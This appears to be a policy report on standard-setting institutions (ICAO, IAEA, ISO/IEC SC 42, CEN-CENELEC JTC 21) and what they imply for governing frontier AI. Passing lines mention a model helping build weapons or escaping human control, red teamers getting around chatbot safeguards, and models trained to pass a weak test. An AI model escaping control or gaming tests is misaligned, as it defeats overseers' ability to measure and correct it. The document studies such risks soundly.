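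The European Parliament and the member countries must approve the proposal before it takes effect, and they may change it substantially. On 3 December 2026, SMEunited and two other groups published SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small companies. Regulation 1025/2012, including the voting rules added in 2022, applies until a new law replaces it.

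## Standards set by treaty organisations: ICAO and the IAEA

EU law gives CEN and CENELEC standards their legal weight. No comparable law covers the whole world, so governments that wanted global safety standards for aviation and nuclear power had to create organisations by treaty and decide how far to bind themselves. They agreed the treaty behind the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 1944, and the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect in 1957. If a country falls well below ICAO's standards, its airlines may be unable to fly where they want, but countries mostly decide for themselves whether to use the IAEA's safety standards.

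### The bargain at Chicago

The United States invited 55 states to Chicago in 1944 to settle how civil aviation would work after the war, according to Uniting Aviation, ICAO's news site. Representatives of 54 nations met there from 1 November to 7 December. Takada's *The Soviet Attitude in the Creation of the Postwar Aviation Order* identifies two serious problems: the Soviet Union suddenly cancelled its attendance, and the American and British delegations clashed over aviation policy. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970.

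According to ICAO, delegates considered four draft plans. Australia and New Zealand wanted international ownership and operation of the main long-distance air services, a plan that the responsible committee rejected early on. Britain wanted an authority with wide discretion to allocate routes, set fares and decide how often airlines could fly. Canada proposed similar powers but wanted fixed formulas to limit them. The United States wanted a body that would handle technical matters and otherwise only give advice.

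American airlines had the most to lose if an international authority rationed routes. According to Papers Past's *Post-War Aviation*, a newspaper report from the opening of the conference, the US government argued that American companies had developed most international air traffic before the war and should not face arbitrary limits after it.

From 12 to 20 November, the British, American and Canadian delegations negotiated almost continuously in private. The main obstacle was the "fifth freedom", an airline's right to pick up and set down passengers at stops along a longer route. With this right, an American airline flying from New York to Cairo by way of London could also carry passengers from London to Cairo. Britain and the United States both accepted that there should be some limit on these passengers so that British airlines could compete for them, but they could not agree on a formula.

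The conference therefore left the disputed economic articles out of the main treaty and put commercial rights into separate, optional agreements. By June 1947, 36 states had accepted the agreement on the two simplest freedoms, which let airlines fly over a country and land there to refuel. The agreement on all five freedoms never had more than 17 parties, and the United States left it in July 1947. Countries instead exchanged many route rights through bilateral agreements. The American Historical Association lists nine that the United States reached by the end of 1945.

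Delegates made much more progress on technical matters and left with 188 pages of draft rules on subjects such as airworthiness and air traffic control. They could separate the technical rules from the commercial dispute because a rule on runway lighting does not determine which airline carries passengers from London to Cairo.

States conceded relatively little in the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944). Each state keeps "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, and scheduled foreign flights need its permission to enter. The treaty does not cover military, customs or police aircraft. But its members must cooperate to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a foreign aircraft has a fatal accident in a member's territory, that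 member must hold an inquiry and let the country of registration send observers.

Members also let ICAO's Council, its governing body, decide disputes, subject to appeal. Every member has agreed to bar an airline from its airspace if the Council finds that the airline is defying a final ruling.

### How ICAO adopts a standard

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the convention. States, regional bodies and companies can propose new rules. Investigators can also recommend them, for example if they conclude that a warning device would have prevented a crash.

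Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes the next steps. ICAO's secretariat, its Council and the Air Navigation Commission (the Council's main technical adviser) review the idea before adding it to the work programme. A group of experts from governments and industry drafts a text. The commission examines the draft and sends it to states and industry for comment. It then makes a final recommendation to the Council, with an impact assessment and an implementation plan.

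ICAO's full membership elects the 36 states on its Council every three years. The Council must include the leading aviation powers, the largest providers of air navigation facilities and countries from every major region. Adopting a standard requires two-thirds of the Council, or 24 votes. The Council then submits the standard to all 193 members, and it takes effect within three months, or later if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of members (97) register their disapproval.

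A standard can therefore take effect for a country that never voted on it, because silence counts as consent. The process typically takes about two years, a year less than the normal limit for an ISO/IEC project.

Members probably accepted this default because they can opt out. Under Article 38 of the convention, a country that finds it impracticable to follow a standard, or considers a different rule necessary, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. If it does not adopt an amendment to a standard, it has 60 days to give notice or explain what it plans to do. ICAO then informs every other member. According to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, the duty to notify does not apply to recommended practices.

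Opting out can have consequences abroad. If an aircraft does not meet an international airworthiness standard, its certificate must list every shortfall, and it may enter another country only with that country's permission. Over the high seas, where no country has sovereignty, aircraft must follow ICAO's rules of the air.

The convention also gives manufacturers time to adjust by exempting aircraft types from a new airworthiness standard if their makers submit a prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. Countries have still had trouble meeting the dates set for certain standards, and a working paper for ICAO's Assembly proposed that the Council investigate why.

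### Auditing the regulators

ICAO began universal safety audits in 1999, after accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains that the auditors examine governments, not airlines. They check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a way to make airlines correct problems. For the audits of 2022 to 2024, they had a list of 790 standard questions. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it gives the auditors satisfactory evidence.

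By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members. It publishes the scores country by country in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, so foreign regulators and travellers can compare them. The average for the 159 countries in its ten-year comparison rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, but progress was uneven:

| Part of the oversight system | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% |
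| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| State authorities and their functions | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The first five parts, which cover setting up an oversight system, improved by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The last three, which cover using it, improved by only 3.7. The gap is especially wide in West and Central Africa, where the 2024 score was 82.6% for legislation but 35.7% for resolving safety problems. These scores suggest that states find it much easier to pass a law than to pay inspectors and act on their findings.

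The audits also showed the limits of Article 38. Over 60% of audited countries had an effective system for identifying and reporting their differences from ICAO's standards, but the rest did not, so a country that has reported no differences may not have checked for any.

ICAO regards the results of repeat audits as a sign that the programme works. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. The overall average gain of about five points is encouraging, but 44% of scores fell. ICAO also had no comparison group of similar unaudited countries, so some of the gains might have happened anyway.

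ICAO takes a long time to audit all its members. *USOAP Insight* (2026), an ICAO newsletter, reports that ICAO completed 20 audits and related checks in 2025, while seven were postponed. At that rate, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once. Its staff identified 2,862 deficiencies that year and closed 985. Serkan Simitcioglu, who runs the audit programme, said in the same newsletter that ICAO needed to explore time limits for old audit results.

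In July 2026, ICAO reported that the average score had reached 69%. It also reported that airlines had 85 accidents on about 38 million flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people. ICAO credits its audits, better technology and other safety measures for the long decline in accidents, but its figures cannot separate their effects.

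### The American assessment programme

A poor ICAO score carries no automatic penalty, but the United States imposes one of its own. Since 1992, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has assessed whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. Like ICAO's auditors, it assesses governments rather than individual airlines. If a country fails, its airlines cannot start new services to the United States. They can generally continue existing services under closer American inspection.

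Under the Chicago treaty, each member can decide whether to admit a scheduled foreign airline, and has to recognise foreign certificates only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. When the United States restricts a country's airlines, it can point to a standard that the other country has also agreed to, which makes the decision harder to dismiss as protectionism.

The penalty affects well-run airlines as well as careless ones. That may be unfair, but it gives the well-run airlines a strong reason to press their government to hire more inspectors. The penalty's effect also depends on the size of the American market. A small country that closed its airports to a large country's airlines would have much less influence, and might do itself more harm.

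### The IAEA's safety standards

The IAEA's founders gave it a weaker mandate over safety than ICAO's. Its Statute, quoted in a poster on the standards by Colgan, Delattre and Pinak, authorises it to "establish or adopt" standards for the protection of health. The agency applies these standards to its own operations, and to activities under other arrangements when the countries involved request it.

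Madsen's *Know the IAEA Safety Standards* describes three levels of document. The Safety Fundamentals set out the basic objective, which is to protect people and the environment from the harmful effects of ionizing radiation, and the ten principles on which the IAEA bases the rest of its standards. They are written in language that non-experts can follow. The Safety Requirements specify what must be done to provide that protection, and countries can use them as a basis for their own regulations. The Safety Guides recommend ways to meet those requirements.

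The IAEA's secretariat and outside consultants draft each safety standard. Five committees, which cover nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies, review the drafts in their fields, and member states can comment. According to an IAEA factsheet, the draft then goes to the Commission on Safety Standards, a group of experts and officials from member states that oversees the programme. If the commission endorses a requirement, the agency's Board of Governors must also approve it. The Director General approves guides, according to IAEA training slides.

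Governments take part at several stages, but they do not have to follow the resulting standards. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* bind the agency itself, and they bind states for operations that the agency assists. For example, the agency's standards apply to its work helping a country set up a radiotherapy centre. If the country builds another centre without that help, only national law applies unless the government has made other commitments.

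Madsen's explanation is that operators have the main responsibility for safety and national governments are responsible for regulating them. Governments also had practical reasons to keep control of regulation. They built different kinds of reactors, often for strategic purposes, and a binding international rule could have forced them to make costly changes or close a plant.

The standards can still influence countries that have no duty to use them, though those countries are free to ignore them. Britain's nuclear regulator used the standards as a benchmark when it reviewed its principles for assessing nuclear sites, according to ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. A regulator with its own experts can save time this way and check its rules against international practice.

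### Safeguards are a separate system

The IAEA is better known for its safeguards inspections, which check that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Inspectors compare a country's records with the material at its sites, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. Most countries have accepted these inspections through binding agreements, usually because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them to.

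The IAEA's safeguards and its safety standards address separate risks. A country could account for all its uranium and still run a dangerous reactor, or run a safe reactor while secretly diverting material. Safeguards inspectors do not certify that a reactor is safe, and their right of entry does not come from the safety standards.

Proposals for AI sometimes blur the distinction between the IAEA's safety standards and its safeguards against weapons proliferation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), which reports remarks by OpenAI's Chris Lehane, describes the IAEA as setting safety standards "to prevent weapons proliferation". An AI body modelled on the safety standards would mainly offer guidance to governments, while one modelled on safeguards would need inspectors, a right of access and something the inspectors could reliably count.

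### What the Convention on Nuclear Safety added

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe and showed that poor reactor safety in one country could harm many others. Governments agreed two treaties that year, on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and on helping countries that suffer them, but neither set rules for running reactors safely.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996, partly filled that gap. It applies to civil nuclear power plants on land and binds its members to maintain nuclear safety laws, assess the safety of their plants and prepare for emergencies. They must also keep their regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. The duties are broad, and the treaty does not make the IAEA's detailed standards compulsory.

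Members check one another's work through peer review. Each country writes a report on how it is meeting its duties, and the other members send written questions about it. Members normally meet every three years, when small groups of countries discuss each report and identify problems that need attention. At the next meeting, members can ask what a country has done about those problems.

The convention gives nobody the right to inspect a plant as part of this review, and a bad report carries no fine or trade penalty, so a country may hide a problem without consequences. But a regulator that expects difficult questions from foreign experts has a reason to fix problems beforehand, and can cite their criticism when asking its own government for more money or independence. The system works best when governments already want safe plants and need help or encouragement, and does much less to persuade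 governments with other priorities.

### Why countries complied

Airlines need permission from foreign governments to fly to their countries, and those governments can withhold it to punish weak oversight. A nuclear power plant operates in one country and often sells its electricity there, so other governments usually have no licence to withhold. They can complain, offer help or refuse to supply equipment and fuel, but they cannot easily close the plant.

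The IAEA has gained some influence by providing assistance, because its standards apply to the work it supports. This influence is weakest over rich countries with large nuclear industries, which can manage without the agency's help. ICAO members' low scores for surveillance and technical staff suggest that many governments lack the means to comply with its standards. A ban on new flights does not provide trained inspectors, so these governments need help as well as the threat of losing routes. The convention allows ICAO to help a country finance and run airports, radio services and other facilities.

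An aviation regulator that finds serious faults in another country's oversight has a practical way to act on them, which a participant in nuclear peer review generally lacks. This does not prove that access to markets works better than peer pressure. Both industries would probably have become somewhat safer without international standards, because airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes and nuclear companies knew that an accident anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry.

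### How far the comparison fits frontier AI

Both organisations rely on national regulators that understand the technology they supervise. Some governments built reactors themselves, and many have decades of experience licensing aircraft and pilots. For frontier AI, a few developers hold much of the technical knowledge, including unpublished test results. An ICAO-style panel could bring in the developers' experts, but the audit scores for technical staff suggest that many governments would struggle to hire people who could judge their advice.

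The hazard is also harder to measure in AI than in aviation. Aviation officials can use the number of accidents per departure to judge whether a problem is getting worse. No agreed measure exists for the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon or escape human control, and waiting for enough disasters to calculate a rate would be unacceptable.

Tests of a model's abilities are an imperfect substitute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes a 2024 statement by Britain's AI safety institute that such tests could not yet certify a system as safe. It also cites the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is unlikely to help a novice make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to give that help.

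An ICAO-style body could audit governments even before anyone had a reliable test for models. Auditors could check whether a country requires developers to report serious incidents, employs qualified evaluators and has the power to stop a release. Like a management system certificate, a good score would be evidence about procedures and not about any particular model.

Standards for AI would also be harder to enforce at borders, because governments can see foreign airliners land at their airports, but people can use a foreign AI model over the internet without customs officials noticing. Governments could order cloud companies and app stores to stop offering a model, which might work against a developer that wanted paying customers. It would work badly if the developer had published the model's weights, because anyone with suitable computers could keep using a copy.

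The FAA's programme may also be difficult to reproduce because the leading AI developers are in so few countries. The United States can usually refuse another country's airlines without losing much. A country that relied on American AI models would have to give up a valuable service to penalise weak American oversight. Many importing countries acting together might have more influence, but each would be tempted to keep buying.

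The IAEA's safeguards are a closer model than its safety standards for controlling who can build frontier models. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate models whose training compute, the total number of calculations used to train them, exceeds a certain amount. The specialised chips used for training come from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors might be able to track them much as they track nuclear material.

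But compute is only a proxy for danger. As algorithms improve, a developer's models could become more dangerous even though an inspector confirmed that it had stayed under the limit. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Some researchers would revise the limit every couple of months, which would be impossible under a procedure that takes two years.

Exempting military use would also leave a larger gap in AI standards than it does in aviation. Passenger jets and fighters are different machines, but the same general-purpose model can write office software for one customer and help plan cyberattacks for another. Governments might still insist on an exemption, as they did in the Chicago Convention, and developers could then claim that some of their most capable models were exempt.

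The Chicago delegates reached agreement partly by leaving commercial rights for later. Negotiators on frontier AI could similarly set aside disputes about chip exports or who should profit from the technology. Separating safety from commerce altogether would be much harder, because a threshold that stops a company from releasing its best model also affects whether a competitor can overtake it.

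## The ISO/IEC committee on AI and its work on advanced models

ISO and the IEC have had a committee for AI since 2018: SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1. Most of its standards apply to AI of any kind, from a program that ranks job applications to a chatbot, and none sets a safety threshold for frontier models. In 2026, however, SC 42 was drafting a method for testing generative AI and had begun preliminary work on the safety of AI models. A US committee also opened a separate project on the risks of frontier AI.

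### How JTC 1 set up SC 42

At a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, JTC 1 agreed to create SC 42, subject to approval by the boards that oversee technical work at ISO and the IEC. The new committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. ISO's board had commented on the plan, and members responded by adding societal concerns to the committee's programme, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The boards completed their approval in May 2018.

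Americans hold the committee's central posts, but experts from other countries lead most of the drafting. ANSI runs the secretariat, as it does for JTC 1, and ISO lists Wael William Diab, from the United States, as chair until the end of 2027. Of the five main working groups in 2025, Irish experts led two, and Japanese, Chinese and American experts led one each. A US-led forum that excluded China would not provide the contact between American and Chinese engineers that this committee does.

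In September 2025 SC 42 had 49 participating and 26 observing national bodies, ten more in total than a year earlier. About a third were from developing countries. More than 800 experts take part, and about 250 people attend each full meeting, half of them online. Organisations with a formal liaison include the OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. ISO's list of liaisons does not include the Frontier Model Forum or any AI safety institute, although their staff could still join through a national body.

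The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) listed 32 published documents and 44 projects under way. By September 2025, SC 42 had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way. A later catalogue page, iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists 45 published standards. At eight publications a year, the committee would need more than seven years to finish its 61 projects. Because the rules normally cancel a project that has not reached final approval within three years, the committee will have to work much faster or lose some of them.

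The committee's published documents cover subjects such as terminology, data quality, explainability and the environmental effects of AI. Recent projects include one on reporting AI incidents and one on the risks of generative AI. The committee has treated more advanced systems as a concern for later. In 2025, its working group on computational methods placed a "potential AGI related topic" five or more years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

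### The management standard and the risk standard

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. The committee set up an advisory group on the subject in October 2019 and approved the project a year later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). It published the standard in late 2023. Drafting had therefore been under way for about two years when ChatGPT brought large language models to a mass market, and the standard contains no requirements specific to frontier AI.

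ISO/IEC 42001 follows the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, which ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) describes as one of the top sellers across ISO and the IEC. Under 42001, a company first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. It then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibility for carrying it out. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society, and chooses measures to deal with them. It compares those measures with a list in the standard and must justify leaving out any on the list. Finally, it audits itself, reports the results to senior management and corrects the faults it finds.

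ISO/IEC 23894, also published in 2023, deals only with risk management. It applies ISO 31000, the general standard on the subject, to AI. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so a company cannot be certified for following it. It places ultimate responsibility with top management and assigns a separate oversight body to monitor how managers handle risk.

A developer worried that its model could help criminals break into hospital networks might use the standard as follows:

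1. Identify the risk: who might misuse the model, how, and whom they might harm.
2. Analyse it: estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, given the existing safeguards.
3. Evaluate it: compare that estimate with criteria the company has already set.
4. Treat it: add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, then judge what risk remains.

The third step depends heavily on the second, because managers can't judge how likely or severe a harm is from a threshold based only on a test score. Ziosi and colleagues compared five companies' safety frameworks with the two risk standards. They want developers to decide in advance which findings would stop development or release, to combine model tests with other kinds of evidence, and to check whether safeguards work. In most of the frameworks, the company did not clearly promise enough staff and money to carry out its own plan.

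The study compared documents, so it could not establish how well any of the five companies manages risk in practice. Audits are supposed to uncover differences between a company's framework and its practice, such as careful engineering despite a vague framework, or failure to follow an excellent one.

### What a certificate would reveal about a model

Suppose a frontier developer applies for a 42001 certificate. Auditors from an outside certification body read its policies, interview staff and examine a sample of its records. They could answer some questions about a new model much better than others:

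| Question | What the audit could establish |
|---|---|
| Did the company assess the model's risks before release? | Whether it has a record of doing so, provided the management system covers that model |
| Did managers follow their own release procedure? | Whether they did in the cases the auditors sampled |
| Can the model carry out a serious cyberattack? | Only what the company's own tests found |
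| Is the company's danger threshold strict enough? | Whether the company has set and applied its criteria, but not whether they would protect the public |
| Would the safeguards stop a skilled attacker? | Whether the company chose and checked safeguards, without an independent attempt to break them |
| Is the model safer than a competitor's? | Nothing, since the competitor may use different tests and criteria |

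A developer could limit the scope of its certificate to the division that sells AI services to businesses, leaving out the researchers training its next model. Customers would have to read the certificate closely to notice, much as buyers of Common Criteria products had to read the security target.

For a year and a half after SC 42 published 42001, certifiers had only general rules on how to audit management systems. In July 2025 SC 42 added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including competence in the subject. Certifiers can also use it within schemes for AI products, but to certify a model as a product, they would need a standard that specifies what the model itself must do. SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment have a joint group to work on schemes for AI systems.

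There is a reasonable case for certifying the organisation instead of the model. Experts interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi pointed out that developers change language models constantly, so a certificate for one version might soon lose its value. A company that reliably retests each new version may deserve more trust than one that passed a single test last year. But a government that wants to know whether a particular model is too dangerous to release would still need that model's test results.

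### A test method and a preliminary project

SC 42 is also writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series of standards on testing AI. In late 2025 MLCommons announced that Part 2, on testing techniques, and Part 3, on verification and validation, had reached the publication stage and cited MLCommons benchmarks as examples.

Part 8 is more relevant to advanced models because it covers benchmarking and red teaming of generative AI. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail, for example by writing prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. Singapore proposed the standard, building on its earlier toolkits for testing AI. Delegates discussed it at SC 42's meeting in Singapore on 20–24 April 2026. SmartCitiesWorld reported that the aim was to make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

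Part 8 was still a proposal at that meeting, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The text may need additions before it suits frontier models. One of Singapore's toolkits is for applications built on language models, such as a bank's customer service assistant. Testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon requires different experts, stricter secrecy and much more effort to draw out what the model can do.

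A benchmark also stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%. Part 8 could stay useful for longer if it sets rules for building and running benchmarks and leaves the choice of tasks to others. MLCommons, which is helping to draft Part 8, says the document focuses on what makes a benchmark useful, including how to keep one relevant as models improve.

SC 42 has also opened a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk, leads the project, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). If the project took all the time the rules normally allow, governments might not have a standard until about 2031.

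Gealy also edits Part 8, co-edits the EU's separate standard on AI risk management and co-wrote Ziosi and colleagues' comparison. Having one person in all these roles may help keep the texts consistent, and it gives the comparison's recommendations an unusually direct route into the drafts. But it also suggests that very few people have both expertise in frontier AI and the time to work on standards.

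### The American project on frontier AI

The most explicit attempt at a formal standard for frontier AI began outside SC 42. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to join a project at INCITS, the US committee that cast the American vote on Office Open XML. The project, INCITS 594202x, will be a framework for the whole process of managing the "unique risks" of the most advanced general-purpose AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

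The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include leading AI developers, supports the work. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, said the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". An American committee may well move faster than SC 42 because it does not need the votes of dozens of countries. It still has to reach consensus among its participants, and the developers have the most experts to send.

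ANSI mentioned no plan to submit the result to ISO/IEC when it announced the project. But ANSI represents the United States in SC 42 and could later propose the finished text through the adoption process, which replaced the fast track. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts can let companies capture a standard, because committees examine the text less thoroughly. If the United States proposed the project to SC 42 earlier, other countries would have more influence, but the work would probably take longer.

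### What the interviews on fairness found

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people about fairness in language models. The interviewees write standards, work for competing groups such as industry consortia, or use standards in government and business. The researchers wanted this mixture because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them written. They relied on interviews partly because nobody publishes good data on who drafts AI standards or who adopts them.

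The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help make language models fairer, but many doubted that technical committees should settle questions of value. One noted that deploying a system that followed the American "four-fifths rule" would be illegal in Britain. Under that rule, a selection process may be discriminatory if it chooses members of a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. An earlier ISO/IEC report treated bias as a special case of inaccuracy and did not directly address fairness.

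Bias in language models was also difficult to measure. SC 42's guidance on treating unwanted bias covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. An auditor can count how many men and women a program selects from a pool of job applicants. But a language model produces text for thousands of purposes, and a user may never know that it described someone else more favourably.

Interviewees disagreed about participation. One said AI standardization was the most diverse standards process they had worked on. Others said certain large technology companies placed experts in several national bodies, which could give a company influence over more than one country's vote. One said well-paid specialists spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.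 Attempts to include more people also slowed the committee's work, because new members reopened questions it had almost settled.

Some frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Interviewees thought these companies had no tradition of standards work and little reason to start, since their models do not need common standards to function. The Frontier Model Forum's support for the INCITS project suggests that developers have become more interested since then, although they have turned first to an American committee.

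These are the opinions of people chosen for their variety, so they cannot measure how much influence any company has.

### Whether the science is ready

The main argument against standardising frontier AI safety is that nobody knows enough yet. For example, researchers cannot reliably convert a model's test score into a probability of disaster. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accepts risk management as a useful framework for safety risks, but examines unsolved problems in applying it to frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum argues that conventional risk management may be inadequate for the most severe risks, partly because developers must prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged.

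A premature standard could do harm. If a committee adopted a weak test of hacking skill, developers could train their models with that test in mind. A regulator might then accept a reassuring score for years, even after researchers had shown that the test missed important abilities. Committee members would have to agree on a replacement, and those whose products passed the old test might be slow to agree.

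Supporters of early standards reply that many useful requirements do not depend on a perfect test. A standard could require a developer to name the person who can stop a release, record why it chose each threshold, retest a model after specified changes, and report serious incidents by a deadline. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets out such steps, drawing on practice in aviation and nuclear power, and stresses that developers can do risk management before the final training run. Such requirements fit Roberts and Ziosi's view that ISO and the IEC should leave detailed model tests to more agile institutions.

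The reply is most convincing for incident reporting. If developers described incidents in the same way, researchers could check which earlier tests had given any warning. That would produce some of the evidence needed for a later standard on model performance. The US Common Criteria programme missed a similar opportunity by not collecting its laboratories' findings.

The argument is less convincing for thresholds, because a company could follow every procedure and still accept a risk that most governments would reject. Procedures also depend partly on science. A rule that developers must retest after a "significant" change is of little use until someone can say which changes are likely to alter a model's dangerous abilities. SC 42 could publish its test methods as Technical Specifications, the ISO/IEC documents for subjects still under development, and keep them separate from the rules on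 responsibility and reporting. Members could then replace a failed test without reopening those rules.

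## European standards for the AI Act and why they were late

The European Union passed the AI Act before anyone had written the standards it relies on. The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission wanted those standards by 30 April 2025. The first gained legal effect in October 2026, after the EU had postponed the duties.

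These standards cover AI used for sensitive purposes, not frontier models as such. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and for those the Commission relies on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in under a year.

### Ten subjects and five working groups

CEN and CENELEC founded their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Denmark's standards body runs the secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2023 the Commission formally requested standards on ten subjects. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists them: risk management, data governance and quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

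The request excluded the Act's rules for general-purpose models. But the standards must still work for a high-risk system built on such a model, for example a recruitment tool that uses a commercial language model.

The Commission also left ETSI out. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the EU reportedly thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand in ETSI.

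JTC 21 has five working groups. One coordinates the programme and looks for gaps and contradictions between the documents. The others cover operations (risk management, quality management and conformity assessment), engineering (including datasets, bias and logging), trustworthiness, and cybersecurity. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with a JTC 21 task group.

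### Why JTC 21 did not simply adopt the ISO/IEC standards

Adopting ISO/IEC texts would have saved time, and JTC 21 used some of them. ISO/IEC leads the work on logging, for instance. But in 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributed this decision to the specific European context.

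The main disagreement was over whose risk the standards should manage. Existing international standards mostly help organisations protect their own objectives, while the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment program wrongly rejected a few disabled applicants, a company could call this an acceptable business risk if it expected few complaints. The Act requires the company to deal with the harm to the applicants, however little that harm costs the company. ISO/IEC 42001 asks companies to consider effects on individuals, but it lets them set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

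Some of the ISO/IEC texts also had the wrong form for a harmonised standard, which must contain requirements that an assessor can check. ISO/IEC 23894 only offers guidance, so it could not have given companies a presumption of conformity.

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and ruled it unsuitable. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited basic differences in the meaning of "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) also identifies a practical gap: neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality standard, includes the legal compliance strategy that Article 17 requires.

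JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286, which follows the structure of Article 17. It also circulated ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard, but a company that follows only ISO/IEC 42001 will not get the presumption of conformity. International companies may have to maintain two overlapping management systems.

JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The recruitment company would still largely decide for itself how many wrongly rejected applicants were too many. The draft is explicitly not meant for risks that organisations themselves face.

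### The missed deadline and the October 2025 shortcut

Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a law firm's briefing, gives the original target for the standards as 30 April 2025. That would have given companies more than a year to prepare before the first high-risk duties were due in August 2026. In February 2025, about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. By mid-April, CEN-CENELEC had told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026.

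That autumn, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's committees intervened. On 30 September they postponed any new JTC 21 project not directly linked to the Commission's request, ETUC reported. At a meeting on 14–16 October they went much further, asking JTC 21 to set up a small group of its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) said the aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

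Leaders of several of the AI projects objected in a letter, summarised in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the standards bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

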